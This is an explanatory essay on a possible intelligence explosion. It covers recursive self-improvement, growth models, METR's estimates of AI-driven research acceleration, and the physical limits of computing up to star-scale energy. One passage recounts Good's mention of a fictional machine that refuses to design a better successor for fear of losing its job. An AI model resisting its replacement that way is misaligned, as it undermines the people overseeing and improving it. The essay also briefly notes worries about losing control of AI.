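# The intelligence explosion: what superintelligent systems might do with vast computing power, and why it is hard to predict

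## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that design better AI systems. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Each generation of systems contributes more than the last to building its successors. An intelligence explosion could end with a very large number of systems far more capable than any human, working with far more computing power than exists today, perhaps on machines the size of planets or powered by the entire energy output of a star.

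How fast progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion is partly a matter of taste. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea, explained in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that "explosive" meant far faster than anything that had happened in any science before. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) sets no threshold, since any choice would be fairly arbitrary. An explosion can level off long before anything becomes infinite and still change nearly everything. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), keeps the word "singularity" for a quantity that becomes infinite in a finite time, and thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent one.

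### Good's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up only a few lines, which come apart into five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is one kind of intellectual work.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
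4. Those machines could design better ones still. An intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are hard to dispute, because the third follows from the definition. The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth, which has two gaps.

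One gap concerns size. Suppose people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If it beats people at design, it can improve on the best thing people can make, which includes itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. That gives a sequence of machines, each better than the last. It does not give an explosion, because such a sequence can flatten out: if every improvement is half the size of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first improvement. Whether the gains shrink, hold steady or grow is a question of fact that Good's few lines leave open. Good did consider in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it odds-on that it did not. (The same article offered 1978 as a guess at the date.)

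The other gap is between what the machines could do and what they would do. Somebody has to set them to work on their successors, and they have to do it. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

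Good assumed less in an earlier paper, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), which grew out of a lecture at IBM. He supposed only a machine "good enough" to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. This premise is safer because a system might judge character badly and write dull poetry, yet still be able to improve the design of AI systems. Davidson and colleagues start from much the same premise, that AI systems can design and build more capable ones.

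Good also expected in 1959 that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having many exceedingly good ones. Instead, AI systems became useful well before they matched people in every area.

Both versions include a warning about control. In 1959 Good thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to make the machines aim to serve human beings. In 1965 the warning was the proviso that the machine be docile. Good also tried to estimate the machine's value. His unit was the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, which someone had put at £100,000 million or more. He thought the value of an ultraintelligent machine might be a million times that, but could be either positive or negative.

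People who quote the passage tend to leave out the proviso, as Gizmodo has pointed out, and Davidson and colleagues end their quotation just before it. The omission matters for predicting what the machines would do, because the proviso gives people a say in how all that ability is used, which may otherwise depend on the machines alone.

### Superintelligence

Most writers now say "superintelligence" where Good said "ultraintelligent machine", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that is far ahead of the most gifted people in nearly every area, from scientific creativity to common wisdom and dealing with others. He leaves open whether it is conscious. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are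 not intellects and are worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a live conversation.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar. It defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, it would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would take a tenth of the time or less. The report limits the experts to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem.

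An AI system might outthink every individual engineer alive but design a worse aircraft than a company of 20,000 engineers would. Such a system could meet Bostrom's definition but would not meet DeepMind's. Both definitions exclude a program such as AlphaGo, which beats everyone at the board game Go but can do little else. When computing power is plentiful, a single AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. DeepMind's definition suits that case better, because it makes more sense to compare millions of copies with an organisation than with one person.

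### Compute, and what makes it "effective"

Engineers measure compute, or computing power, in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding two numbers. A machine's speed is how many FLOP it performs per second, written FLOP/s. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million.

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Suppose clerks add up a bakery's receipts by hand, and each addition counts as one operation. If each clerk does one operation per second, ten clerks do ten, which is one order of magnitude more than a single clerk, and a hundred clerks do a hundred, which is two orders of magnitude more. The clerks can also use better methods. When forty customers have bought the same loaf, for example, a clerk can multiply once instead of adding forty times. If such methods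 halve the steps in a day's work, the hundred clerks get through as much as two hundred would have done before. This doubles the office's effective compute without changing its compute.

In AI, the better methods are software. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and improved algorithms need only about a third as much compute to reach the same result. The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. Each factor is uncertain, and the errors compound. A decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. In principle, that would be enough to run ten billion copies of every AI system running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

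*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares two OpenAI language models, released about four years apart, to show how much several orders of magnitude more effective compute can improve a model. Training GPT-4 took between 100,000 and a million times as much effective compute as training GPT-2. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that meant very little, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science, law and history.

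Effective compute is an imperfect measure. Researchers estimate the software gain by measuring how much less compute a system needs to reach a fixed score on some test, so the estimate depends on the test. There is also no agreed way to convert effective compute into ability. Genewein and colleagues say that tenfold growth in effective compute every year might bring anything from steady to exponential gains in what AI systems can do. The two factors multiplied to give effective compute have different limits. Physics limits how many operations a given mass can perform per second, while better methods can't reduce the arithmetic below the minimum a task needs, which is unknown for most tasks.

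### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems already do work that would have counted as expert work a few years ago. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) sums up in its title the latest results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The models' judgement is improving more slowly. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Recursive self-improvement has partly begun. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno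 a la IA* (2026) reports a METR estimate that the AI company Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did up to October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from using AI, though Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants.

### Three separate questions

People often conflate three questions about an intelligence explosion: whether it will happen, how much computing power would follow, and what the systems, or whoever controls them, would do with it.

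Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Davidson and colleagues describe an explosion that better software alone could drive, which might end before anyone had built many new chip factories. Abilities would increase greatly while the amount of hardware stayed roughly the same. A civilisation that grew at an ordinary pace for long enough could also surround its star with computers without ever going through an explosion. Nor does the rate of growth determine how the computing power is used. A star's worth of it could go into proving theorems, running simulated people or outguessing a rival, or it could sit idle.

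The questions are related, and the third bears on the second because nobody builds computers without wanting something from them. Bostrom made this point about hardware forecasts in 1998, writing that studies of what is physically feasible show at best what will happen if people want it to, but not when. A forecast that computers will fill the solar system therefore assumes a use worth the trouble, even if the forecaster doesn't name it.

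Yet researchers have studied the uses least of the three, and have neglected them from the start. Good said in 1962 that nobody needed to work out how the machines would communicate, since they would suggest the method themselves, and in 1965 that he was in no position to guess what principles later machines would devise. Half a century later, Hutter complained that a leading philosophical analysis of the singularity, by David Chalmers, did not show what a society of ultraintelligent beings might look like, and then tried to describe one himself. Genewein and colleagues sketch a few possibilities, including huge collectives of near-identical copies and markets of diverse specialists, but then say the subject is outside the scope of their report. MacAskill and Moorhouse come closer to covering it, with chapters on digital minds and on resources in space, but their main concern is what people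 should do now to prepare.

This is understandable. Researchers can study the growth of AI by extrapolating from years of data on chips, spending and algorithms, and they can study the limits of computers using physics. They have no comparable evidence for the third question, because no superintelligent system has ever existed. Answering it also seems to require predicting what a mind smarter than ours would do, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought impossible. Part of the answer depends on values and ownership, which a model of economic growth or a calculation about heat can safely leave out. And the best use of a planet-sized computer probably seems less urgent than the possibility that people will lose control of AI within a few years.

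None of this makes the question hopeless. Parts of it yield to physics, parts to reasoning about goals, and parts perhaps to nothing, so a forecaster has to take it in pieces:

1. Judge whether AI research would accelerate once AI systems do most of it, and how sharply. This decides whether the rest concerns the coming decades or a remote future.
2. Estimate how much computing power there could be, and how many minds it could run.
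3. Work out how anyone would have to build a computer the size of a planet or a star system. Heat and the travel time of signals make such a machine good at some tasks and bad at others.
4. Establish what a forecaster can predict at all about a more capable mind.
5. Look for uses that would serve almost any goal, since predicting these does not require knowing the goal.
6. Estimate the uses that depend on what the systems or their owners value.
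7. Allow for many owners who compete, trade or coordinate. An owner with rivals may be unable to afford the use it would choose if it were alone.
8. Test the whole method against past forecasts and against the AI systems that exist now, where a wrong prediction has a chance of showing up.

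## Judging whether AI research would accelerate, and how sharply

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops through which AI systems can speed up their own development. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms and training methods. These produce better AI systems, which find further improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI systems design chips that do more operations per dollar, so more AI systems can run and work on the next chips. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more chip factories and the machinery and power plants those factories need.

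The loops run at very different speeds. New software can run on existing machines, but a new chip design has to go through a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives examples that range from seconds to decades. An AI system might redesign its own scaffold (the program that supplies it with tasks and tools) in seconds. A better way of training models takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the finest chips could take decades. Each loop also has a physical limit, though growth could slow long before reaching it.

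A feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the gains may shrink from one round to the next. Good's argument didn't rule this out. For example, engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and for most of that time chips improved at a fairly steady rate.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, treated the size of these gains as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and whether that return rises or falls as it continues. He thought human evolution was evidence against steeply falling returns. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although both steps brought large gains in ability.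 This is suggestive at best, since natural selection works very differently from a research laboratory. Yudkowsky wanted the rival positions stated as formal models of returns so that people could test them against history.

### The standard growth model

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how technology grows:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

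A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The other two symbols stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- λ (lambda) measures how much researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by a factor of only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, because some of them duplicate work.
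- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by about 30%.

With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, technology's percentage growth keeps falling. Jones attributed its continued exponential growth to an increase in the number of researchers.

AI changes the equation because better technology can now supply the researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for their efficiency, meaning how much research they do per unit of compute. Then the research workforce is the compute available, C, multiplied by A:

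L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the software loop runs much faster than anyone can add chips, C is roughly constant. The constants can then be gathered into a single number, k, and the exponent into another, r:

dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because r is then above 1. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, percentage growth slows even though AI systems are doing all the work. With λ at 0.7, for example, r is 1.2 if β is 0.5 and 0.8 if β is 0.9.

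The table shows how A grows in these cases when it starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. The solution for r = 1.2 is A = (1 − t/5)^(−5), where t is time in years. As t approaches 5, the bracket approaches zero and A goes to infinity, so the curve has a vertical asymptote, or a singularity in Hutter's sense.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
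| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year the three curves are so close that they would be hard to distinguish using noisy measurements, but after four years they are far apart. Each time A rises 32-fold, the growth rate doubles if r = 1.2 and halves if r = 0.8.

Nearly everyone who uses these models expects the equation to fit for a while and then fail before any real quantity becomes infinite. Because A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ord points out that nobody has properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also use their time to become smarter.

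### Why a vertical asymptote is hard to reach

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential heads for a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this comes from the particular form of the equation. Suppose A rises at some speed f(A) that depends on its current level. Climbing a small distance dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the length of the whole climb:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

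If the integral is finite, there is an asymptote. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. In the example with r = 1.2, the integral is exactly 5 years.

But f(A) can grow faster than A and still fail the condition. The simplest case is f(A) = A log A, for which the total time is infinite. Starting from A₀, the solution is a double exponential, A₀^(e^t). If A₀ is 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but the curve has no vertical asymptote. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues, because they learn a little from each other. Ord admits that the range of such functions is narrow, and that duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push growth outside that range.

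His other, more important correction is that AI systems improve in steps, whereas the equations above treat improvement as continuous. Somebody has to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute anything. Ord calls the time from one system to the next the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, however small, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite.

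If improvements arrive once a year in the example with r = 1.2, A goes from 1 to 2, 4.3, 10, 26 and, after five years, 76. The continuous version would have become infinite by then.

An asymptote is possible only if generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Generation times of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

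Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. Solomonoff's researchers would reach this minimum in just under four years, and after that computers would get about 4,000 times faster every year. This is ordinary exponential growth with no asymptote, but it would still be hard to keep up with.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely, and expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress starts exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before, and eventually levels off.

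This also means that no finite run of data can confirm or rule out an asymptote unless the forecaster already knows the form of the equation. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on indefinitely has no asymptote, though many people who saw the first three months would conclude that one was coming. Whether there is an asymptote may not matter much for planning, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would put a decade of progress into each year.

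### What AI companies have measured

The most detailed outside study of a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

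The headline estimate, a rough doubling of pace, covers only well-specified tasks and is very uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. One index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

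METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had contributed substantially in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could give competitors a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know how much AI was speeding up the research.

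The effect is hard to measure directly. METR (2026) tried to time software developers working with and without AI, but a growing number refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it, so the data probably left out the people who benefited most. Counting code has other problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that researchers at least doubled their effective output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

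AI agents are better at some research tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, while the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

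Google DeepMind seemed to be an exception. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. At the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for faster development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). A measured trend deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, especially one from a company trying to show that it has caught up with its rivals, though progress may have sped up between the two reports.

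Forecasters draw different conclusions from these data. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts rely too heavily on tidy benchmark tasks that a computer can mark. He argues that the tasks AI can handle inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that this gap widened between June and October.

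Naam is right that benchmarks overstate what AI systems can do, and METR's estimate for Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks. But he uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not published comparable figures, so he can't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic. An assistant that could never run a project can still speed it up greatly by reliably doing short tasks that each save a researcher an hour, many times a day. The disagreement is mainly about whether the speed-up compounds, and a doubling of pace does not settle this.

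### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A company can double its pace of research by buying a better tool and then stay at the new pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for a stronger effect. It calls this self-sustaining acceleration: progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers, the compute and other outside inputs stop growing.

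We can apply their test using rough numbers. The efficiency of AI algorithms has been tripling every year, and the research effort behind it has roughly tripled too. So each tripling of effort has produced about one tripling of efficiency. For progress to sustain itself, each tripling of efficiency has to produce AI systems good enough to triple the research effort.

Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Those seven points would have to triple the research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 15% more effort per point.

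Cunningham and colleagues then compare this with what Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Engineers later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The true figure may be lower, since the engineers probably overestimated their gains. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

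This is the most useful calculation available because it shows what acceleration would require, but its answer is fragile. An average over 16 points hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. The paper lists another estimate, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year if improvements at every stage of development are counted. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold drops to between 7% and 8%, and even the 16-point average of 9% would exceed it.

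In the standard model, if tripling research effort triples efficiency, then λ and β are about equal and r is about 1. If AI took over all the research and nothing else held it back, the software loop would then be at the boundary between steady and accelerating growth, and small errors in the data would determine which of the two a forecaster predicted.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), doubts that machine intelligence could grow quickly for long enough to leave people far behind, partly because good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping computer chips improving at the same rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

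This is a serious problem for human research, but the growth model already accounts for it with β, which measures how much harder ideas become to find. Growth still accelerates if the supply of AI researchers increases fast enough. The chip industry had to recruit and train its extra researchers, whereas an AI company gets more AI researchers from every improvement in efficiency. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is large in many industries, but not that it is larger than λ in AI.

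Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, and Ord notes that the same programs' odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially, so whether the growth looks fast or slow depends on the scale. A fairer measure would be what the extra ability achieves in research, which the 15% test is meant to measure.

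His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. A process can't go much faster than its slowest essential part. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of computation that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one came to need no compute at all, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of research than with others, and think this will probably produce growth spurts that end when the parts AI has helped less hold back the rest.

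The most likely bottleneck is compute for experiments. In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went on final training runs, and most of the rest went on experiments. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips would have plenty of ideas but would wait a long time to test them. They might need fewer experiments if they chose them better, but nobody knows how far good judgement can replace compute. One attempt to estimate this from past spending was inconclusive. In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. So they value the agents highly, but not enough to give up most of their compute.

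Compute could hold back the software loop in another way. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large models. If most improvements are of this kind, software progress will slow once the supply of chips stops growing, however many AI researchers are looking for them.

The hardware loops could then become more important. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which train better AI. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration depends on the combined strength of the loops, so several that are too weak individually can still produce it together. But growth would have to wait for factories and power plants, which local opposition can delay. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

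AI researchers disagree about which limits matter. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

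Most interviewees at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Company researchers had seen more of the recent progress firsthand, but they also had more reason to believe in what they were building. The sample was not random, and the interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. The interviews are better evidence of what researchers disagree about than of how many hold each view.

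METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months. But according to the passages that thezvi quotes, METR was not confident in this assessment, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

### A range of speeds

A forecaster therefore has to consider a range of outcomes. At the slow end, AI keeps research going at about twice its old pace but the gains do not compound, so ten years of progress at the old rate would take about five. In a middle case, AI takes over most of the research, and the generation time falls until training and experiments keep it from falling further. If this made progress ten times faster, those ten years would take one. At the fast end, several generations of AI systems follow one another within months, and the same progress takes less than a year, before research reaches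 some limit.

Judging by the evidence from Anthropic, the slow end seems to reasonably describe what one company has already achieved. The faster cases depend on compounding that nobody has yet demonstrated, but the data are too poor to rule them out. However fast the software improved, vast computing power would come only after the hardware loops had time to run.

Some measurements would narrow the range. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. The fast end of the range would become more plausible if these times kept falling from one model to the next, and much less plausible if they settled at several months. The research gain from each new model also matters. A gain that stayed above 15% per index point over several releases would be far more worrying than enthusiastic answers in one survey.

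It would also help to know how agents perform on the research tasks they do worst, because people will remain the bottleneck there. The most direct test would be whether a company's progress keeps speeding up when its staff and compute stop growing for a while. If it did, the loop would be sustaining itself. No leading company is likely to try this on purpose, but a shortage of chips or money might force one to.

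## Estimating how much computing power there could be, and how many minds it could run

Physics limits both how much energy anyone can collect and how much computing each joule can buy. This makes the eventual size of computers easier to estimate than the date. A watt is one joule per second, so a first estimate needs only two numbers:

operations per second (FLOP/s) = power (watts) × efficiency (FLOP per joule)

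Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies advanced AI, estimates that today's chips perform about 10^13 (10 trillion) FLOP per joule. This is generous, since chips get near it only at peak speed with low-precision arithmetic.

### The energy available

In March 2025 Forethought estimated that data centres used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that, so AI used between 0.1% and 0.3%. The world generates about 3.5 × 10^12 watts on average, which gives AI between 3.5 and 10.5 gigawatts. AI has grown since, so the top of the range, 10^10 watts, is a better starting point:

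10^10 W × 10^13 FLOP/J = 10^23 FLOP/s

The true figure may already be several times higher, but that matters little when the next steps are factors of a thousand or more.

In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, compares the roughly 10^13 watts that people use for all purposes with the 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that reach the top of the atmosphere. Harvesting 5% of that sunlight would yield 10^16 watts, or about a million watts for every person alive. At today's efficiency, that much power would support 10^29 FLOP/s of computation.

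Earth could not support much more than this, because nearly all the energy a computer uses turns into heat, and the planet loses heat only by radiating it into space. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount. If fusion reactors added 10^16 watts, it would have to radiate 8% more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the temperature would rise by about 2%, or nearly 6°C, before any feedback from clouds or melting ice. Solar panels would warm the planet less per watt, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway, but the available sunlight and space limit how much power they can supply. Far more computing power would have to be built away from Earth if the planet were to stay habitable.

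The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about two billion times what reaches Earth. A Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun, could capture much of it. If it captured everything, today's chips could run

3.8 × 10^26 W × 10^13 FLOP/J ≈ 4 × 10^39 FLOP/s

The last step is to include the power of other stars. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how many galaxies a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. The number is finite because the universe's expansion is accelerating, which carries distant galaxies away too fast to catch. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and probes at 99% of the speed of light about 4.1 billion. With about 3 × 10^11 stars per galaxy, the faster probes could reach about 10^21 stars. Most stars are much dimmer than the Sun. If their average output is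 a tenth of the Sun's, they would together provide as much power as 10^20 Suns, or about 4 × 10^46 watts.

Launching the probes would take surprisingly little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local materials. In their most energy-intensive design, launching probes to every reachable galaxy takes six hours of the swarm's energy output. If the machine instead weighs 500 tonnes, which they regard as a safe upper bound, the same design takes about 11,000 years of output.

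If expansion is this easy, other civilisations could have done it already. Civilisations in about 77 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out five billion years ago at half the speed of light, yet nobody has seen any sign of them. Intelligent life may be very rare, but expansion may also be harder than these calculations suggest, or few civilisations may want it. The figure for reachable stars is therefore much less certain than the one for the Sun.

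### The least energy a computation can cost

Better chips would do more with the same energy, up to a point. A memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 holds 0 after someone erases it. Two possible states have become one, which lowers the entropy of the memory. The second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much entropy to appear somewhere else, normally as heat. The minimum energy, known as Landauer's limit, is

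E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, erasing one bit costs at least 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. One joule therefore pays for about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

Forethought converts erasures into arithmetic by considering a chip that works with 8-bit numbers. Each operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits. With a small allowance for intermediate steps, the total is about 10 erasures per FLOP. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, three million times today's efficiency. At that efficiency, the Sun's output would power about 10^46 FLOP/s.

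The upper limit on computing power depends on the precision of the arithmetic and the temperature of the computer. Higher-precision arithmetic erases more bits per operation. A colder computer uses less energy to erase each bit, but it needs more surface area to shed its heat.

Reversible computing could avoid Landauer's limit, which applies only to operations that lose information. For example, a circuit that replaces the numbers 3 and 5 with 3 and 8 has added them without erasing anything, because subtracting 3 from 8 recovers the 5. A computer built from such steps could in principle use far less energy, but it would fill up with intermediate results and have to run the steps backwards to clear them. It would also have to work slowly to waste little energy, and correcting errors would still mean erasing bits. The ceiling of 10^46 FLOP/s therefore applies only to ordinary computing, and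 nobody knows how far engineers could take reversible computing.

The table sets out the whole ladder. Its last two columns divide by 10^15 FLOP/s, a rough figure for one human brain.

| Energy source | Watts | FLOP/s, today's chips | FLOP/s, near Landauer's limit | Brain-equivalents, today's chips | Brain-equivalents, near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of electricity | 10^10 | 10^23 | 3 × 10^29 | 10^8 | 3 × 10^14 |
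| All energy people use | 10^13 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^32 | 10^11 | 3 × 10^17 |
| 5% of Earth's sunlight | 10^16 | 10^29 | 3 × 10^35 | 10^14 | 3 × 10^20 |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^39 | 10^46 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^31 |
| All reachable stars | 4 × 10^46 | 4 × 10^59 | 10^66 | 4 × 10^44 | 10^51 |

### How much room AI has to grow

Forethought estimates the same limits as orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute, which brings in software as well as hardware:

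- **Software, about 12.** A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to need 10^29, five orders of magnitude more. People also learn from poor data, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible learning method. Forethought thinks these add another 4 to 10, for a total between 9 and 15.
- **Chips, about 6.** Current technology leaves room for a 200-fold improvement, a little over two orders of magnitude. The rest assumes that some new kind of chip approaches Landauer's limit.
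- **Production on Earth, about 5.** AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%, and solar power increases the energy supply 3,000-fold. Together they give a factor of 300,000.
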